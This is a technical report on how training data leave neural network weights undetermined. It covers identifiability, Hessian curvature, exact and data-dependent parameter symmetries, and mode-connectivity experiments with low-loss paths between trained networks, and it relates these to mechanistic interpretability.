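# Mode connectivity and flat valleys: how training data leave the weights of a neural network undetermined

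## Weights, loss and identifiability

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers using examples, but the examples rarely determine them uniquely. Training the same network twice on the same data produces two settings of the numbers that are far apart but fit the data about equally well. A continuous path of settings that also fit the data usually connects the two, a property called mode connectivity. Starting from either setting, the numbers can also be changed in many ways that hardly affect the network's outputs for the data. These findings from deep learning theory also matter for mechanistic interpretability, a neighbouring field whose researchers try to work out from a trained network's internals how it gets from input to output.

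### A network as a function

The simplest kind of network, the feedforward network, consists of units arranged in layers. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a unit as a function that takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant b called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function σ to the total. The unit therefore computes σ(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. A popular choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

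Each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers, and their units are hidden units. A hidden unit's output for a given input is its activation. Activations depend on the input, but the multipliers and biases are fixed after training. In this report, "the weights" means the list θ of all the multipliers and biases in a network. The network is a function f(x; θ) of its input x, and a network with n weights corresponds to a single point in n-dimensional space.

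A network small enough to write out has one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

f(x; θ) = v₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + v₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂) + c

The network has seven weights. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, b₁ = 0, b₂ = −2, v₁ = 1, v₂ = −1 and c = 0, the function is zero for negative x, equals x between 0 and 2, and stays at 2 for larger x. The notation f(x; θ) also covers large language models, which have billions of weights and more elaborate layers.

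### Loss and training

Training needs a measure of how badly the network does. Given m examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, the loss is the average error over them:

L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ compares one output with its target, for instance by squaring the difference. Since the examples do not change, L depends on θ alone and can be pictured as the height of a landscape above the space of weights. The loss does not depend on the network's outputs for inputs outside the dataset, so two weight settings can give the same outputs on every training example and different outputs elsewhere.

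Training starts from random weights and takes many thousands of small steps to reduce the loss. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and points in the direction of steepest ascent, so each step moves the weights the opposite way, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, because averaging over all the examples takes much more computation. A mode is a low-loss weight setting that a training run reaches.

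Petersen and Zech point out that repeatedly applying σ generally makes the loss non-convex, so runs from different starting weights need not reach the same minimum, as they would if the landscape were a single round bowl. They also note that networks in practice typically have more weights than training examples. With more unknowns than conditions, there is little reason to expect one solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) describe a training run as a map from the starting weights and a record of every random choice to the final weights. The random choices include which examples fall into which batch, any random alteration of the examples (such as flipping an image), and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. If all of these are fixed, the final weights depend only on the starting weights. Ordinary runs fix neither the starting weights nor the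 random choices, and they can finish in many places because, according to Kwok and colleagues, symmetries and connected minima give a network many ways to represent the same function or a similar one.

### Slope and curvature

How tightly the loss constrains a weight at the end of training depends on the curvature of the loss. Consider a single weight w, with all the others held fixed. Moving w a small distance δ from a minimum w₀ changes the loss by roughly L′(w₀)δ + ½L″(w₀)δ². The slope L′(w₀) is zero at the minimum, so only the curvature term remains. If L″(w₀) is 2, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01. If L″(w₀) is 0.0002, it takes a step of about 10 to raise the loss by the same amount.

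Zero curvature at a point does not determine how much the loss changes farther away. A loss that does not depend on w has zero curvature everywhere, so w can take any value without changing it. The function w⁴ also has zero curvature at w = 0, but it rises to 1 at w = 1.

With n weights, the second derivatives form an n-by-n table called the Hessian, H. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. A small move δ away from a minimum raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. Because H is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors. These are directions in weight space, and, as in the one-variable case, a step of length t along one with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λt². If λ is tiny, the weights can move a long way in that direction with little increase in loss. If λ is zero, the loss does not change to this order of approximation,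 though higher-order terms can still change it, as with w⁴. These directions rarely line up with individual weights. Moving along a flat one typically raises some weights and lowers others to compensate.

### Two ways for a parameter to stay unknown

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the observations can determine it uniquely. In *Think before you fit*, a guide for biologists who fit equations to measurements, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) distinguish structural from practical identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if one could recover it from infinite, noise-free data, and practically identifiable if one can recover it with acceptable precision from the finite, noisy data available.

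Suppose a café sets the price of a coffee by adding a mark-up to the cost of the ingredients, and a customer wants to learn both figures from her bills. Each bill equals the number of coffees times the sum of the two figures. The cost and the mark-up are structurally unidentifiable because she can learn only their sum, however many exact bills she collects.

Now suppose she wants the separate prices of a coffee and a croissant. Her bills show only totals, and she has always ordered one of each. Again she knows only a sum, but this time it is because of what she has ordered. A single bill for two coffees and no croissant would give her both prices, so they are only practically unidentifiable. (The "infinite data" in the structural definition must therefore include every kind of order, not just endless repeats of one.) Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) explain in *On structural and practical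 identifiability* that more measurements of the same quantities can resolve practical unidentifiability, while structural unidentifiability calls for rewriting the model, for example by replacing the two parameters with one.

Both problems appear identically in the Hessian. Let the loss be the average squared error in the predicted totals. With one coffee and one croissant on every bill, the eigenvalue is 4 in the direction where both prices rise together and 0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The eigenvalues are also 4 and 0 for the ingredient cost and the mark-up when every bill has one coffee. So curvature measured on a dataset is not enough to tell whether a direction is free because of the model or because of the data.

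A small change to the orders makes the zero eigenvalue slightly positive. Suppose the café sells by portion size, and her portions are 1.01 and 0.99 one day and 0.99 and 1.01 the next. The second eigenvalue is then 0.0004, and she could work out both prices from exact bills. But moving fifty cents from one price to the other changes each bill by only one cent, so if the till rounds to the nearest ten cents, she again can't work out the individual prices. She can still estimate their sum well. As Preston and colleagues note, a combination of parameters can be practically identifiable when the parameters themselves are not.

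The threshold for calling a parameter "practically unidentifiable" is partly a matter of choice. Wieland and colleagues apply the term when the parameter's confidence interval is infinitely long, whereas Preston and colleagues ask whether the uncertainty is acceptably low. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) describes the lack of an agreed mathematical definition as an open problem. Any statement about how many directions in weight space the data leave free therefore needs a stated tolerance.

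Curvature at one point also cannot always show how well the data determine a parameter. Wieland and colleagues recommend a more laborious check, the profile likelihood, which involves holding one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and recording the lowest loss. In some of their examples, the quadratic approximation gives a parameter a finite range although the profile stays low however far the parameter moves in one direction. In others, the approximation is flat although the profile rises. How much a parameter affects the output can also depend on its value. In Preston and colleagues' example, the model 1 + 1/θ, moving θ from 0.1 to 0.2 takes the output from 11 to 6, but moving it from 1,000 to 2,000 takes the output from 1.001 to 1.0005. They warn that a parameter that makes no difference in the setting where the model was fitted can become critical when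 the model is used elsewhere.

Neural networks have both kinds of looseness. As an example of the structural kind, *Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based Training of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2026) gives three ReLU units without biases whose outputs are added: max(0, au) + max(0, bu) + max(0, cu). If a, b and c are all positive, the output is (a + b + c)u for any positive input u and zero for any negative input, so no sequence of inputs can determine the three weights separately. The café's mark-up had the same problem. However, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that most ReLU architectures have some weight settings that the complete function determines, apart from exact symmetries such as renumbering the hidden units. The practical kind occurs in the seven-weight network if every training input lies between 0 and 2. The second hidden unit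 then outputs zero on all the data, so v₂ can take any value. A single training input of 3 would determine v₂, given the other weights.

A common test of practical identifiability is to refit a model from several random starting points and check whether the parameters agree. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) uses this test in fitting biological equations. Training a neural network twice is in effect the same test, and the two sets of weights differ. The runs may have ended in separate minima with high loss between them, or at two points in one long valley of low loss, and the distance between the end points does not distinguish these cases.

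### What a mechanistic account is

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which records the outputs a network gives for different inputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the activations and the weights that produce them to explain how the network computes its output. A mechanistic account usually includes features and circuits. A feature is a structure in the space of activations, often a direction, whose presence predicts a concept and whose alteration changes the behaviour connected with that concept. A circuit is a portion of the network's computation that produces a particular behaviour. It consists of components or features and the connections that carry information between them.

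The algorithm is a level above these. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, say that a satisfactory explanation needs a "what", the simpler algorithm that the network follows, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. Their example is a network that recognises rectangles, in which certain parts might detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part check that there are four right angles. Suppose we read one step of the algorithm off the activations and work out the next step by hand. For the explanation to be consistent, the result must match what we read off the activations after letting the network run to that next step.

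We can also explain how the seven-weight network computes its output. Its first hidden unit computes how far x exceeds 0, its second computes how far x exceeds 2, and the output is the first amount minus the second. Another setting of the same seven weights gives f(x) = 2 − max(0, 2 − x) + max(0, −x), which is the same function on every input. Its hidden units instead compute how far x falls short of 2 and of 0, and the output is 2 minus the first amount plus the second. Whether these are two mechanisms or one mechanism described in two ways depends on how fine-grained an account one wants, and cannot be determined from the outputs.

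A researcher who studies a trained network can read its weights θ directly. But because the training data leave the weights undetermined, her explanation of the network may not hold for the next training run, and it may rest on details that the data never required. Even if the weights were unique, several explanations might fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues extend the statistical term "identifiable" to this case, calling explanations identifiable if exactly one meets fixed standards of validity. They observe that researchers in the field appear to assume such uniqueness. Barez and colleagues, however, warn that a direction which steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

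How much freedom do the data leave in a network's weights, beyond what the architecture's exact symmetries allow? If many weight settings fit the data equally well, is there still one correct mechanistic account of what the network learned?

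## Four senses in which two weight settings are the same

To measure how much freedom the data leave in a network's weights, one has to decide when two weight settings θ and θ′ count as the same. There are four common standards, from the strictest to the loosest:

- Identical everywhere: f(x; θ) = f(x; θ′) for every possible input x.
- Identical on the data: f(xᵢ; θ) = f(xᵢ; θ′) for every input xᵢ in the dataset.
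- Close on the data: the average squared difference between the two outputs, over the dataset, is at most a tolerance ε.
- Equal in loss: L(θ) and L(θ′) are the same or nearly the same, whatever the individual outputs.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) make similar distinctions in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. They separate weight changes that preserve the network's output, and therefore the loss, from changes that preserve only the loss. They also separate changes that do so for all inputs from changes that do so for one batch of data or on average over a distribution.

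### A function with two weights

The function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is enough to show that the four standards differ. Its inputs might be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, in units where the average of x₁² is 1.

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the outputs w₁ and w₂. Two weight settings that give the same output on every input must therefore be identical, so this function has no exact symmetries.

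Now suppose that x₂ = x₁ throughout the dataset. The output becomes (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so the data can fix only the sum of the weights. The settings (1, 1) and (11, −9) are identical on the data, where both give 2x₁, but not on every input. On (1, 0), which never occurs in the dataset, the first gives 1 and the second gives 11.

Neighbouring pixels are rarely exactly equal, so let x₂ = x₁ + n, where n is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Moving the weights by (t, −t) changes the output by tx₁ − t(x₁ + n) = −tn, so the average squared change is 0.0001t². Going from (1, 1) to (11, −9) means t = 10, which gives an average squared change of 0.01. A typical output on the data shifts by about 0.1, while the output on (1, 0) shifts by 10. The two settings are no longer identical on the data, but they are close at a tolerance of 0.01. Raising both weights by t gives an average squared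 change of about 4t², which is forty thousand times as large.

Two weight settings can have the same loss even if they give different outputs. In the earlier example with x₂ = x₁, suppose the target is 2x₁ and the loss is squared error. Weights that add up to 1 give the output x₁, and weights that add up to 3 give 3x₁. Their errors are −x₁ and x₁, so their losses are equal. Similarly, if two image classifiers each mislabel a tenth of the images, with no overlap, they have the same error rate but give different labels to a fifth of the images.

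### Exact symmetries of the architecture

The function f = a·b·x also has two weights, but here the freedom to change them does not depend on the data. Replacing (a, b) with (ca, b/c) leaves the output unchanged for every x, because c cancels. For example, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. The settings equivalent to (1, 1) form the curve ab = 1. A straight step from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) changes the product to 1 − t², so the average squared change in the output is t⁴ if the average of x² is 1. This direction is flat at (1, 1), in that its curvature is zero, but only a path along the curve stays on the valley floor.

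Full-sized networks have the same kind of freedom in several places, along with a freedom of a different type that comes from the order of the units. A network with one hidden layer computes

Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

plus an output bias, where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit j and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives the permutation symmetry from this formula in one line: a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Two hidden units can trade places as long as each takes its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight with it. The same holds in every hidden layer of a deeper network, because each unit of the next layer also adds up what it receives. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), this works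 for any activation function, and a layer of d units has d! orderings. Ten units already have about 3.6 million. These orderings are normally separate points in weight space with no exact path between them, and two training runs can end at different ones, which is why researchers often reorder one network's units to match another's before comparing the two.

ReLU units add a continuous symmetry. For any α > 0, max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) writes out this rule for networks of any depth. In the seven-weight network introduced earlier, the second hidden unit has w₂ = 1, b₂ = −2 and v₂ = −1. With α = 10 these become 10, −20 and −0.1, and the unit still contributes −max(0, x −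 2) to the output. Each hidden ReLU unit has one such free scale factor. Sigmoid and tanh units do not, because doubling their input does not double their output. However, tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have a larger continuous symmetry in their attention heads. These are components that carry information between the tokens (words or fragments of words) of a text. A head multiplies the vector xₙ for each token by a matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results, and multiplies this average by a second matrix W_O. If pₙ is the share that token n has in the average, the head's output is

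W_O (Σₙ pₙ W_V xₙ) = Σₙ pₙ (W_O W_V) xₙ

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attention head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through their product, W_O W_V. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W_V with G·W_V and W_O with W_O·G⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. This is the same symmetry as in f = a·b·x, with matrices in place of numbers. If W_V turns each token's vector into a list of 64 numbers, G has 64 × 64 entries, so this symmetry alone gives the head 4,096 free directions.

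The shares pₙ also depend on the query and key matrices, and in the original design only the product of these two matters too. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that this freedom shrinks in models with rotary position encoding, now a widespread way to represent word order. This method places a rotation between the query and key matrices, with angles that depend on how far apart two tokens are. A matrix G and its inverse then cancel only if applying G before or after these rotations gives the same result, which reduces the 4,096 free directions to 64 for a head of size 64. The freedom in W_O W_V does not change. Tran and colleagues also prove that, for almost all weight settings, these matrix changes and the reordering of heads are the only exact symmetries of an attention layer.

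### Equivalences beyond the standard ones

In ReLU networks, permutation and rescaling do not always account for every exact equivalence. For example, no reordering or positive rescaling turns one of the two equivalent settings of the seven-weight network into the other, because their hidden units switch on in opposite directions. The two settings still compute the same function because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), so reversing a unit leaves a linear remainder, z. The remainders of max(0, x) and −max(0, x − 2) are x and −(x − 2), which add up to the constant 2, and the output bias absorbs it.

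With a single hidden layer, the remainders cancel only by a coincidence among the weights. In a deeper network, a unit in the second hidden layer can compensate for them. That layer receives only the outputs of ReLUs, which are never negative, so a unit there with positive weights and a positive bias is always on and acts as a linear function. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar show in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) that such a unit can absorb the remainder when other units reverse direction. They describe every exact equivalence for typical weight settings in one class of networks with two hidden layers, and give an efficient procedure for deciding whether two settings in this class compute the same function. They also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers determines its own weights, up to permutation and rescaling, but the whole network does not,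 so checking a network layer by layer can miss some equivalent weight settings.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, had earlier listed several mechanisms behind such extra equivalences. A unit may stay off for every possible input, so small changes to its weights have no effect. Two units in consecutive layers may never be on together, so the weight between them has no effect, because at least one of them outputs zero on every input. A later unit may also erase distinctions that earlier layers made. The activations of a layer may all lie in a flat slice of the space available to them, so the weights of a unit in the next layer can change in certain directions without changing its output.

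To find out how common these hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several small architectures. For each setting, they computed the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at many random inputs and counted how many of these gradients were linearly independent. This count estimates the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function. In networks of depth 4, the count reached the maximum that permutation and rescaling allow in 25% of settings at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. These shares may be too low, because a finite sample of inputs can miss some of the ways a function can change. They also describe random weights in very small networks, and training could make hidden symmetries rarer or more common. Still, they suggest that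 even when an architecture has been proven to have identifiable weight settings, random initialization may rarely produce one.

For networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, reordering units and reversing their signs are the only exact equivalences at almost every weight setting. The exceptions are called reducible networks, which could compute the same function with fewer hidden units. A network is reducible if a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, if its incoming weights are zero, or if two units have incoming weights and biases that are the same or exactly opposite. In each case, some weights can change without changing the function. For instance, when two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

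Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, proved that all the settings equivalent to a reducible one form a single connected set. The proof relies on a spare unit, one whose outgoing weight is zero. Its incoming weights can change to match those of another unit without affecting the output. The other unit's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the spare unit, which leaves the other unit spare. Repeating these steps swaps any two units without ever changing the function, so orderings that would otherwise be isolated points become part of one valley. If half of the hidden units are unnecessary, seven straight segments are enough to join any two equivalent settings. A setting chosen at random has probability zero of being reducible, but Farrugia-Roberts notes that training is not a random choice and may favour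 such economical solutions.

### Agreement that holds only on the data

Training data can leave the weights much more freedom than the architecture alone does. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give a method for changing the weights of a layer that has more hidden units than there are examples, without changing the network's outputs on those examples. Given k examples, the method selects k hidden units whose activations on them are linearly independent. The weights of all the other units can then take any values, because new outgoing weights for the selected units can restore the original outputs. For each output, these new weights are the only solution to k equations in k unknowns. In a network with five inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no biases, ten examples leave 540 of the 600 weights free to take any value. The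 output on an eleventh example would usually change.

This recipe does not apply directly to large training sets, which have far more examples than a layer has units. Large training sets can still leave weights free because their inputs follow regular patterns, as in the two-pixel example. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studied networks whose designers had deliberately removed the permutation symmetry, for instance by fixing or deleting a different set of connections for each hidden unit. No two units in such a network are interchangeable on all inputs, but units can still be interchangeable on the data, because a unit with no connection to one pixel may be able to recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels. Removing an architecture's exact symmetries therefore does not make its weights identifiable in practice.

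### Behavioural loss

Deciding whether two settings are close on the data requires a measure of the distance between their outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues define the behavioural loss of a setting θ relative to a trained network θ* as

L_B(θ | θ*) = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − f(xᵢ; θ*)‖²

where the sum runs over the m inputs in the dataset and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all output numbers. This has the form of an ordinary squared-error loss, with the trained network's own outputs as the targets, right or wrong. It is zero only when the two settings are identical on the data, and "close on the data" means L_B ≤ ε. The costs in the two-pixel example, 0.0001t² and 4t², are behavioural losses. A further advantage is that θ* is always at a minimum of its own behavioural loss, so one can study the surroundings of a network that had not finished training.

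The ordinary loss cannot show whether two weight settings give the same outputs, because it can stay constant while the outputs change. Suppose the function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with the target 1. Its loss is ½[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]. All the settings on a circle centered at (1, 1) have the same loss, and no two of them give the same outputs. The data determine both weights, but someone who checked only the loss along this circle would find a flat valley and might conclude that the data leave a direction free. Mode connectivity is also defined by the loss, so a low-loss path between two modes may pass through networks that give different outputs.

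For squared error, the lower the loss two settings share, the less their outputs can differ. The triangle inequality implies that two settings with the same loss L have a behavioural loss of at most 4L relative to each other, and opposite points on the circle reach this limit. Two networks that fit every training target exactly must therefore agree on all the training data. Language models are trained with a different loss, which never comes near zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Equal loss is therefore weaker evidence that two language models give the same outputs. For these models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

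Because the behavioural loss is an average, it can hide a large change on a few inputs. A value of 0.01 may mean that every output changed by 0.1, or that one output in 10,000 changed by 10 and the rest did not change. A series of moves that are each within the tolerance ε can also end at a network that no longer counts as the same as the first. In the noisy two-pixel example, with ε = 0.01, the settings (1, 1) and (11, −9) are close, and so are (11, −9) and (21, −19), but the behavioural loss between the first and the last is 0.04. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of ε as an open problem and advise choosing it to suit the question being studied. For example, when comparing several training runs on one task, the natural tolerance is about the size of the differences between the runs.

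### What new data can change

Adding one example with the input (1, 0) to the two-pixel dataset leaves only one pair of weights that fits the data exactly. The new example fixes w₁, and the others fix the sum w₁ + w₂.

The approximate freedom is harder to remove. If the input (1, 0) makes up one example in 10,000 of the noisy dataset, moving the weights by (t, −t) adds a further t²/10,000 to the loss, roughly doubling the increase that the move caused before. At ε = 0.01, each weight can still move about 7 units, down from 10. If such inputs made up a tenth of the data, the limit would be about 0.3.

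No dataset can separate a from b in f = a·b·x, because every output depends only on their product. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) makes the same observation about the symmetries of attention scores, which hold for every pair of tokens regardless of the data distribution. A researcher can remove this freedom by convention, for example by describing an attention head through W_O W_V instead of the two separate matrices, and the description will be right for every input. The settings (1, 1) and (11, −9), however, make different predictions for the input (1, 0), so a researcher who treats them as the same network by convention can no longer say what it predicts for that input.

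## Low-loss paths between separately trained networks

Suppose two training runs start from different random weights and end at modes θ₁ and θ₂. The simplest way to check whether both lie in one valley is to compute the loss along the straight line (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ as t goes from 0 to 1. In most networks, the loss rises steeply towards the middle. A curved path between the modes could still keep the loss low, even though the rise along the straight line suggests that they are isolated.

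Finding a low-loss path between two trained networks shows that they are connected, and anyone can check the result by measuring the loss at closely spaced points along the path. If a search finds no such path, the networks may still be connected, because the search may have missed a better path. Whether they count as connected also depends on how much loss counts as low. Any two networks are connected if the threshold is as high as the highest loss on the straight line between them, so a claim of connection means little without the highest loss on the path.

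### Training a curve

Two research groups independently found such paths in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, held the two ends of a curve fixed and trained the part in between. Their simplest curves have one adjustable point β, which is itself a complete setting of the weights. One type is the quadratic Bézier curve:

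φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)β + t²θ₂

The other is a polygonal chain that goes straight from θ₁ to β and then straight from β to θ₂. Whatever β is, t = 0 gives θ₁ and t = 1 gives θ₂. Training adjusts β to reduce the average loss over the curve:

ℓ(β) = ∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt

Each training step draws a random t between 0 and 1, builds the network with weights φ(t), and computes the gradient of its loss on a batch of examples. It then moves β against this gradient, multiplied by the coefficient of β in φ(t), which is 2t(1 − t) for the Bézier curve. Garipov and colleagues report that a pass through the data usually took less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

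For the function f = a·b·x, a path with one bend can connect two solutions while keeping the loss low. If the target is x and the average of x² is 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². The settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit perfectly. Halfway along the straight line between them, a and b are both 1.25, so their product is 1.56 and the loss is 0.32. A Bézier curve with control point β = (0.75, 0.75) passes through (1, 1) instead, and the loss on it never exceeds 0.00025.

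Because ℓ is an average, it can be low even if the loss has a narrow peak somewhere on the curve. Garipov and colleagues therefore also measured the loss at 121 evenly spaced points on each finished curve. They mainly studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. The table gives some of their results for the Bézier curve. The training loss includes a small penalty on large weights.

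| Network, dataset | Training loss at the ends | Highest on the line | Highest on the curve | Test error at the ends | Highest on the line | Highest on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
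| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

An error of 90% with ten categories, or 99% with a hundred, is no better than guessing. On the curve, the test error never rises by more than two percentage points. Garipov and colleagues also connected two small recurrent networks that predict the next word in newspaper text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words over which a model spreads its prediction. Perplexity on the test text was 79 for the two trained networks, 616 at the worst point of the straight line between them and 84 at the worst point of the curve.

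Accuracy alone would have been too weak a test. In a ReLU network without normalization layers (which rescale activations), multiplying the weights by a positive number t and the biases in layer i by tⁱ scales all the final outputs by the same factor, so the network still picks the same category. One can therefore shrink θ₁ almost to zero and grow θ₂ back from almost zero without losing accuracy anywhere except at zero. But the training loss rises substantially on this path, because outputs close to zero give every category nearly the same probability. The trained curves also keep the loss low, and networks along them make different predictions, so these networks are not just rescaled copies of the end points.

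### Bending a chain of networks

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method called AutoNEB from chemistry, where researchers use it to find the easiest route from one arrangement of a molecule's atoms to another. It starts with a row of intermediate weight settings, or pivots, on the straight line between two modes. If each pivot simply moved downhill, the pivots would slide away from the ridge towards the two ends and leave a gap just where the loss is highest. AutoNEB therefore moves each pivot only sideways. If τᵢ is a vector of length 1 that points along the chain at pivot pᵢ, the pivot moves in the direction

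−(∇L(pᵢ) − (∇L(pᵢ)·τᵢ)τᵢ)

which is the downhill direction with its component along the chain removed. Before each step, the method spaces the pivots evenly again. After each cycle of a thousand or more steps, it checks nine points between each pair of neighbouring pivots and inserts a new pivot where the loss is well above the value interpolated from the neighbours. Draxler and colleagues ran 14 such cycles for each pair of modes.

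A single search can still end on a path with high loss. But if one path joins network A to network B and another joins B to C, the two form a path from A to C, and its highest loss is the higher of their two peaks. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture, connected one of them to all the others, and then looked for better paths to replace the worst ones.

On CIFAR-10, the modes of a 20-layer ResNet had an average training loss of 0.016, and the highest points of the connecting paths averaged 0.032. The test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. For a 100-layer DenseNet, in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier ones, the training loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0026. The barriers were clearer on CIFAR-100, where the training loss of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 0.04 to 0.30 and its test error from 30.3% to 32.4%. An untrained network has a loss of about 4.6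 on that dataset, so even the worst points on these paths keep most of the reduction in loss from training.

### Doubts about the first results

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, had trouble repeating both experiments. They found that the training script released by Garipov and colleagues uses the same random seed by default, so running it twice as instructed gives two networks with identical starting weights. They compared the directions of the trained weights in each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities were between 0.45 and 0.98 for two networks trained with the default seed, and below 0.08 in every layer when the seeds differed. When they tried to connect the two networks trained with different seeds, the training loss on the curve rose above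 1.15.

The script alone does not establish their conclusion that the published curves joined only networks that were already close. It uses the PyTorch library, but Garipov and colleagues state that they ran their curve-finding experiments in TensorFlow. The endpoints in those experiments were also far enough apart for the straight line between them to reach chance-level error. The failed attempt is still a reason to doubt that the method works reliably.

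AutoNEB did no better in four runs by Tian and colleagues on 20-layer ResNets with the original settings. Peak training losses were between 0.52 and 1.65, compared with the published average of 0.032. Part of the gap may come from the search for replacements, which the published figure includes and a single run does not. Even so, the loss on two of these paths rose most of the way to 2.3, the loss of an untrained network on CIFAR-10.

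### Moving one layer after another

Tian and colleagues developed a method that takes small steps from one network towards the other and repairs the damage after each. It repeats four operations:

1. Move the weights of some layers a small fraction of the way towards the destination.
2. Rescale each of these layers so that the variance of its weights returns to its original value. Averaging two unrelated lists of numbers with the same variance halves the variance, and the shrunken weights make further training harder.
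3. Train the network briefly until its loss falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Rescale the layers again and record the result as the next point on the path.

The choice of which layers to move matters most. Moving every layer at once worked for a small digit classifier but not for larger networks. The method therefore usually starts by moving the layers nearest the input, then adds deeper ones in stages while the earlier layers keep moving.

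Tian and colleagues tested at least ten pairs of independently trained networks for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, the convolutional network DLA, and a compact transformer for images. The training loss stayed below 0.1 on every path, and each path ended at a distance of less than 0.1 from its destination in every layer. For one ResNet-18 path, extra tuning and computation kept the loss below 0.006. They also found paths for other convolutional networks, including EfficientNet, MobileNet, RegNet and ShuffleNet, and for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on ten categories of ImageNet photographs. They ran some of these additional experiments only once. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and most of the other networks have fewer. Finding a ResNet-18 path took 21 hours on one H100 processor.

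The method can also join networks trained with different settings. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step, so a network trained with stronger weight decay ends up closer to the origin of weight space. To join networks trained with different weight decay, Tian and colleagues first moved one network towards the origin along a low-loss path until its weights had the right variance, and then moved it towards the other network. They suggest that all modes found by ordinary training may belong to a single connected region, but note that no theory yet supports this.

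The method outputs a list of separate points, so the loss could rise sharply between them. For the compact transformer, Tian and colleagues checked 50 points on each segment between neighbours, and the loss stayed low.

### Image generators and language models

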